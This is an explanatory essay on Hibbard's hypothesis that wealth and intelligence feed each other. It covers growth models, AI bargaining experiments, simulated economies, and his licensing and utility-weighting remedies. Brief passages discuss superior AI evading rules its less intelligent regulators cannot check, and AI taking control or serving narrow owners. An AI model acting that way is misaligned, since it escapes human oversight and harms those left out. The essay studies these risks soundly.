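Alexander and Hibbard also correct a small error in the original definition of running time. An evader's running time can depend on the digits the predictor has played, so the new definition uses the longest time over all possible sequences of those digits. After two rounds, for example, this is the longest of the times for 00, 01, 10 and 11.

Their main change is to separate the idea behind the measure from the scale it uses. The idea is to judge a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it beats can grow. The list of primitive recursive functions is one scale for that growth. They call it "somewhat arbitrary", and other scales could replace it.

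Ordinary numbers cannot provide a complete scale, as *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* proves. Suppose that every function had a number, that faster growth always meant a higher number, and that the numbers had no upper limit. One could then choose functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on with numbers above 0, 1, 2 and so on, and define

g(n) = f₀(n) + f₁(n) + … + fₙ(n)

This function outgrows every function in the series, so its number would have to be higher than every whole number. No ordinary number is.

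One alternative is Big-O notation, which computer scientists use to classify running times. For example, a predictor might learn every evader whose running time is at most some constant multiple of n². This classifies predictors without giving them a number. Another alternative is ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. On one such scale, the first infinite ordinal, ω, corresponds to a growth rate of n, ω² corresponds to n², and ω^ω corresponds to nⁿ. A predictor's score shows what kind of opponent it can beat. But like Hibbard's original scale, this one has a ceiling, and all predictors above it score infinity. Alexander and Hibbard also try two more exotic number systems that make finer distinctions, but these depend on a mathematical object that no one can write down explicitly. Like the original, all the new versions are uncomputable.

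Alexander and Hibbard suggest measuring a more general AI by ordering it to act as a predictor and cutting off all its other inputs. They acknowledge that an agent could be poor at this game but very intelligent in other ways, and that one could just as well rate it by how well it plays chess.

The hierarchy measure would have given Hibbard's 2011 model of society a proven link between intelligence and computing, but it would be of little use for comparing real agents. An evader that plays a thousand 0s, then a 1, and repeats this forever needs very little computing, yet a lookup table that covers only five rounds cannot predict when the 1 will come. A predictor with all 1,364 table entries would therefore score near the bottom of the scale, and so would one with a fifth as many.

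## Economic argument and later evidence: whether wealth and intelligence feed each other

The rest of Hibbard's case for the divergence hypothesis is an economic argument a few sentences long. He writes that all human brains have roughly equal processing capacity and intelligence. Books, computers and other people can help a person think, but nobody can yet buy a better brain. Hibbard expects biotechnology, nanotechnology and information technology to change that this century. People will pay for more intelligence because it helps them earn more, and they can spend their earnings on still more intelligence. He predicts that this "positive feedback loop" will amplify the differences between people, perhaps until the most intelligent speak languages that others can never learn.

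### Rough equality of intelligence

Hibbard had already defended the premise of rough equality in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) and *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008). In both papers, he pointed out that computers could already match the chess skill that set the champion Garry Kasparov apart from other people, but not the skills he shared with everyone, such as using language. Hibbard concluded that people's differences are small compared with what they have in common. Language models can now hold a conversation, so language no longer separates people from machines, but engineers took much longer to reproduce it than to beat Kasparov.

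In the 2008 paper, rough equality is one of the assumptions behind the social contract, the laws and customs by which people live together. The law already gives children different rights from adults, and Hibbard expects it to make similar distinctions among adults if their minds become very unequal.

Hibbard notes in the same paper that some people are nearly a million times as wealthy as the average, even though intelligence is roughly uniform, which complicates the argument. The disparity could mean that a slight advantage in intelligence is worth an enormous amount of money, which would make the feedback loop strong, or that wealth depends mostly on other things, such as inheritance and luck, which would make it weak. Hibbard leans towards the first explanation in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, where he credits the rise of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett to "the quality of their minds",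 but he doesn't estimate how much wealth comes from intelligence.

### The political danger

In a workshop talk at AGI-11, *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, Hibbard drew a political conclusion from the feedback between wealth and intelligence. He argued that the greatest threat from AI would come from combining superior intelligence with corruptible human nature. He expected political support for designs that stop AI from taking control of everyone, but also expected politics to favour partnerships between AI and the rich and powerful.

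In chapter 10 of the 2015 edition of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard calls the greatest risks "political rather than technical." The largest trucks, ships and computers are orders of magnitude larger than the average ones, and he expects the same of minds once people can manufacture them. This comparison is a reason to expect a wide range of intelligence but not a feedback loop, because a ship's size doesn't cause it to grow larger. Hibbard thinks the most likely future is that people of average intelligence cannot compete, but the most intelligent provide for them out of compassion.

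Average people would also have no say in that future, because they would lack the neurons to learn the languages used in the important discussions. This would stop the teaching in Definition 2, through which knowledge can spread between agents. Hibbard has no evidence that such languages would arise. A superior mind could presumably explain its conclusions in simpler words, as adults do for children, but Hibbard's point is that children don't take part in the decisions.

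### When a feedback loop widens the gap

A feedback loop can make everyone more intelligent without making them more unequal. A simple model, which is an illustration and not Hibbard's, shows when the gap widens. Let c be an agent's processing capacity, and let it grow at each step by

0.1 × cᵃ

The exponent a describes how growth depends on the capacity an agent already has. Two agents start with capacities of 1 and 2.

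| a | First agent after 1 step | Second agent after 1 step | Ratio after 1 step | Ratio after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.18 | 4.56 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.14 | 1.95 | 1.78 |

All three rows contain a feedback loop, because capacity always produces more capacity. But the ratio between the agents' capacities rises only if a is greater than 1, which economists call increasing returns. With a = 1, the agents are like two bank accounts with the same interest rate. The difference between them grows from 1 to 1.61 after five steps, but the second agent always has exactly twice as much as the first. Hibbard doesn't say whether "divergence" means a growing ratio or a growing difference, and a growing difference requires much weaker conditions.

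In all three rows, the first agent also eventually reaches any capacity the second has now. A language too hard for it today would be within its capacity later, so "never" is true only if the languages also keep getting harder.

A contest can widen the ratio between two agents' capacities even without increasing returns. Suppose agents with capacities of 1 and 2 compete at each step for a prize of 0.3 units of capacity. If they split it in proportion to their capacities, they get 0.1 and 0.2, and the ratio stays at 2. If the stronger agent takes everything, the ratio rises to 2.3 after one step. Hibbard's lookup-table experiments resemble the second case because each round had a single winner.

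The exponent a also combines two separate relationships. If intelligence is proportional to capacity raised to the power p, income is proportional to intelligence raised to the power q, and agents spend all their income on more capacity at a fixed price, then a = p × q. For example, if doubling an agent's capacity makes it only 1.41 times as intelligent (p = 0.5), but doubling its intelligence quadruples its income (q = 2), then a = 1. Evidence about only one of these relationships therefore isn't enough to determine whether the gap will widen.

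### What more money buys

People cannot yet buy better brains, but they can rent AI models of different quality. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that more capable models usually cost more to use, but that where paying more brings little improvement, a cheaper version may be good enough for most routine tasks. Suppose one model costs fifty times as much per task as another and scores 22% higher on a test. Taken literally, these figures would make p about 0.05, so q would have to be nearly 20 for a to reach 1.

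Test scores aren't that kind of scale, however. The better model's extra points may come from tasks that the cheaper one can't do at all, and a customer may value those tasks highly.

A wealthy user can also run many agents at once. Sharp and colleagues describe three ways access to AI agents can be unequal: whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Several limited agents can sometimes outperform a better one, but the benefit of adding more may fall sharply if they are all alike. Sharp and colleagues propose this framework but do not test it. They think agents could widen or narrow existing gaps, and they call for better ways to measure which is happening.

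### What more intelligence earns

Experiments in which AI models bargain with each other provide evidence about q, the relationship between intelligence and income. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products such as cars and electronics. The seller knew the estimated wholesale cost and the buyer did not. The most profitable seller, GPT-4.1, made 13.3 times as much as the weakest, GPT-3.5, but only about 40% more than a typical competitor, since most models made about 9.6 times as much as GPT-3.5. Larger models of the Qwen family got better deals than smaller ones, as both buyers and sellers.

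In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and let a Claude model buy and sell real belongings for them, with no human involved in the negotiations. In two of the four parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned either the stronger model, Opus 4.5, or the weaker one, Haiku 4.5. The mean price was about $20, and for the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38.

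The people with the weaker model, Haiku, hardly noticed their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If people can't tell that a weak agent is costing them money, they have little reason to pay for a better one, so a gap could persist even among people who can afford to close it. But the participants were volunteers from one company, and Anthropic did not let them spend their gains on better agents.

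In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran a larger experiment of 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did.

But stronger models did not always get a larger share of the profit. Within OpenAI's family, replacing the buyer GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%, whereas Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. Instructions about how patient to be, which anyone can change for free, explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively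 had no significant effect.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that a better agent can earn its owner more money. They don't show increasing returns, because none measures how income changes with intelligence on a common scale. They also end once the deals are made, so no winner reinvests the earnings. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) cites the results of Zhu and colleagues in support of a "dangerous feedback loop" much like Hibbard's, but the second half of that loop, in which wealth buys more intelligence, still rests on argument.

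### Artificial societies

Simulated economies run for longer and could in principle include both the effect of intelligence on wealth and the effect of wealth on intelligence. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), characters with more education tend to be wealthier (rank correlation 0.648). Median wealth rises from about 0.05 million coins in the lowest education group to 13.39 million in one of the highest. But the simulation reserves some occupations for educated characters, so its rules help to create the link. The correlation also can't show whether education made characters wealthy or their wealth paid for the education.

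*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a simulated labour market in which agents can give up immediate income to improve their skills. Inequality grew when agents could copy themselves and do several jobs at once, as software can. A greater variety of jobs partly offset this by letting agents specialize. The model leaves out the cost of computing, which is central to Hibbard's hypothesis.

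In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi and Pudasaini (2026) put 100 language-model agents in charge of wages, prices and businesses in a simulated town. After two simulated weeks, the agents' wealth had a correlation of 0.964, where 1 would mean no change in their relative positions. After 26 weeks, the correlation was 0.752. The drop is a reason not to draw conclusions from short simulations, but it doesn't show whether the gap between rich and poor widened, because the correlation can stay at 1 even as that gap grows.

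*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) measures agents' activity rather than their intelligence, although its title sounds closest to Hibbard's hypothesis. Venkatesh and Cui recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents that were solving problems together. In large groups, the most active 10% of agents contributed up to 34% of the activity. All the agents used the same language model, instructions and tools, so the "elites" were no more intelligent than the others.

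The agents' influence came from attention. Venkatesh and Cui model the chance that an agent will build on a claim as proportional to xᵝ, where x is the activity the claim has already attracted. If one claim has 1 response and another has 2, the claim with 2 has a two-thirds chance of getting the next response when β = 1, and a four-fifths chance when β = 2. An early lead can therefore grow by itself. This is good evidence that agents with equal minds can end up with very unequal influence, so unequal influence does little to show that their minds have diverged.

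### Equal advice, equal returns

One argument against the loop is that AI might give everyone equally good advice. The Astral Codex Ten essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a version in which AI does all the work, including founding companies, and everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser. Everyone's capital then grows at the same rate, so someone who starts out a thousand times as rich as a neighbour stays a thousand times as rich. This is the a = 1 row of the table, in which inequality lasts forever but its ratio doesn't increase. The essay gives several reasons why even this inequality might not last, including wealth taxes, which its author considers fairly likely. Large families could also divide fortunes, but the author doubts that this would matter much, because some rich people would keep theirs whole.

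Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains why returns might not stay equal. Until now, accumulating capital has tended to limit itself. More hammers are of little use without more hands, so additional capital earns less and wages rise. Robots that can do all the work would remove this limit. If everyone then had the same tax rate, saving rate and rate of return, and suffered no sudden losses, income inequality would settle at a very high level. Trammell suggests a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person gets everything. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63.

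But rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because some investments are open only to large investors. Even a small advantage matters if it lasts. In the illustrative model with a = 1, if the second agent grew by 12% per step instead of 10%, its lead would increase from 2 times to about 12 times after 100 steps. Good advice can't remove the advantage of being allowed to invest in a private company, although Trammell accepts that AI might make such investments easier to share.

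This is a stronger argument for diverging wealth than Hibbard's, but it doesn't require growing differences in intelligence. Two people could have identical AI advisers while one became far richer than the other. For Hibbard's hypothesis to hold, the richer person would still have to buy better intelligence and gain an advantage from it that cheaper intelligence couldn't provide.

### Hibbard's remedies

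Hibbard proposes in the 2011 paper that any human or machine with more than natural human intelligence should need a license, available only to those whose values meet "certain altruistic standards". The 2008 paper describes what these standards might be. A licensed mind would have to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds, and give more weight to reducing unhappiness than to making happy people happier. It would also acquire more computing resources only if it expected the resulting improvement in its predictions to make others happier overall.

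This last rule would interrupt the feedback loop directly, because an agent could no longer buy capacity just to become richer. But the agent makes the forecast itself, and a less intelligent regulator would struggle to check it. Hibbard acknowledges that greater intelligence can find ways around rules, so he wants designers to create minds that have no wish to evade them, though someone would then have to verify what those minds value.

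A license also needs a threshold. Neither the universal intelligence measure nor the hierarchy measure can provide one, since no program can calculate either. As a practical alternative, Hibbard suggests counting how many people a mind can know well, which is about 200 for a human and could be billions for a large server. This count gives some indication of a mind's power to manipulate society, but a machine could be brilliant at designing weapons without knowing anybody.

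Hibbard wants the public to decide on such rules democratically. In the 2005 paper, he argues that voters can shape policy on issues they care about, but that lobbyists usually decide the rest. He therefore calls for a public movement like those for environmental protection and consumer safety. He also recommends international treaties, and public funding to help regulated projects outcompete illegal ones. The debate would have to happen early, while ordinary people could still follow it. Hibbard hopes there will be time, because a superintelligent machine would need long experience to learn how the human world works.

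Another remedy concerns whose interests an AI serves. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard contrasts two formulas for scoring an outcome:

Equal weights: Σ f(u_d) / |D|

Unequal weights: Σ c(d) · u_d

Here u_d is how highly person d values the outcome, |D| is the number of people, and c(d) is the weight of person d, which might be that person's share in the company that owns the AI. The weights add up to 1. The function f gives more importance to improvements for the least satisfied people.

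Suppose three people own 80%, 10% and 10% of an AI. Plan A is worth 0.9 to the main owner and 0.2 to each of the others, while plan B is worth 0.6 to the main owner and 0.7 to each of the others. Weighted by ownership, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.62, so the AI chooses A. With equal weights, and leaving out f for simplicity, A scores 0.43 and B scores 0.67, so the AI chooses B.

The main owner has an obvious reason to prefer the second formula. The first also requires the AI to know what every person values, which in Hibbard's design means watching everyone closely. He calls the design "collectivist and intrusive" and says it conflicts with his somewhat libertarian instincts.

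Hibbard also argues that the people who design and manage advanced AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether or not the law recognizes this. He wants their work to be public so that they can't secretly use it for themselves. Openness would help outsiders discover an AI with unequal weights, but it could also help a rival build one.

Hibbard is unsure whether one superintelligent system or many would be safer, and calls the choice "a real dilemma". Many systems with different owners would compete, and no one could confidently predict how that would affect people. The systems might negotiate shared goals, as people do in politics and business. A single system would avoid this competition but would have absolute power, and whoever controlled it would be greatly tempted to change the weights. Even if one system were better, competing companies and countries might each build their own, and those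 barely able to build one might compromise on ethics to avoid being left without one.
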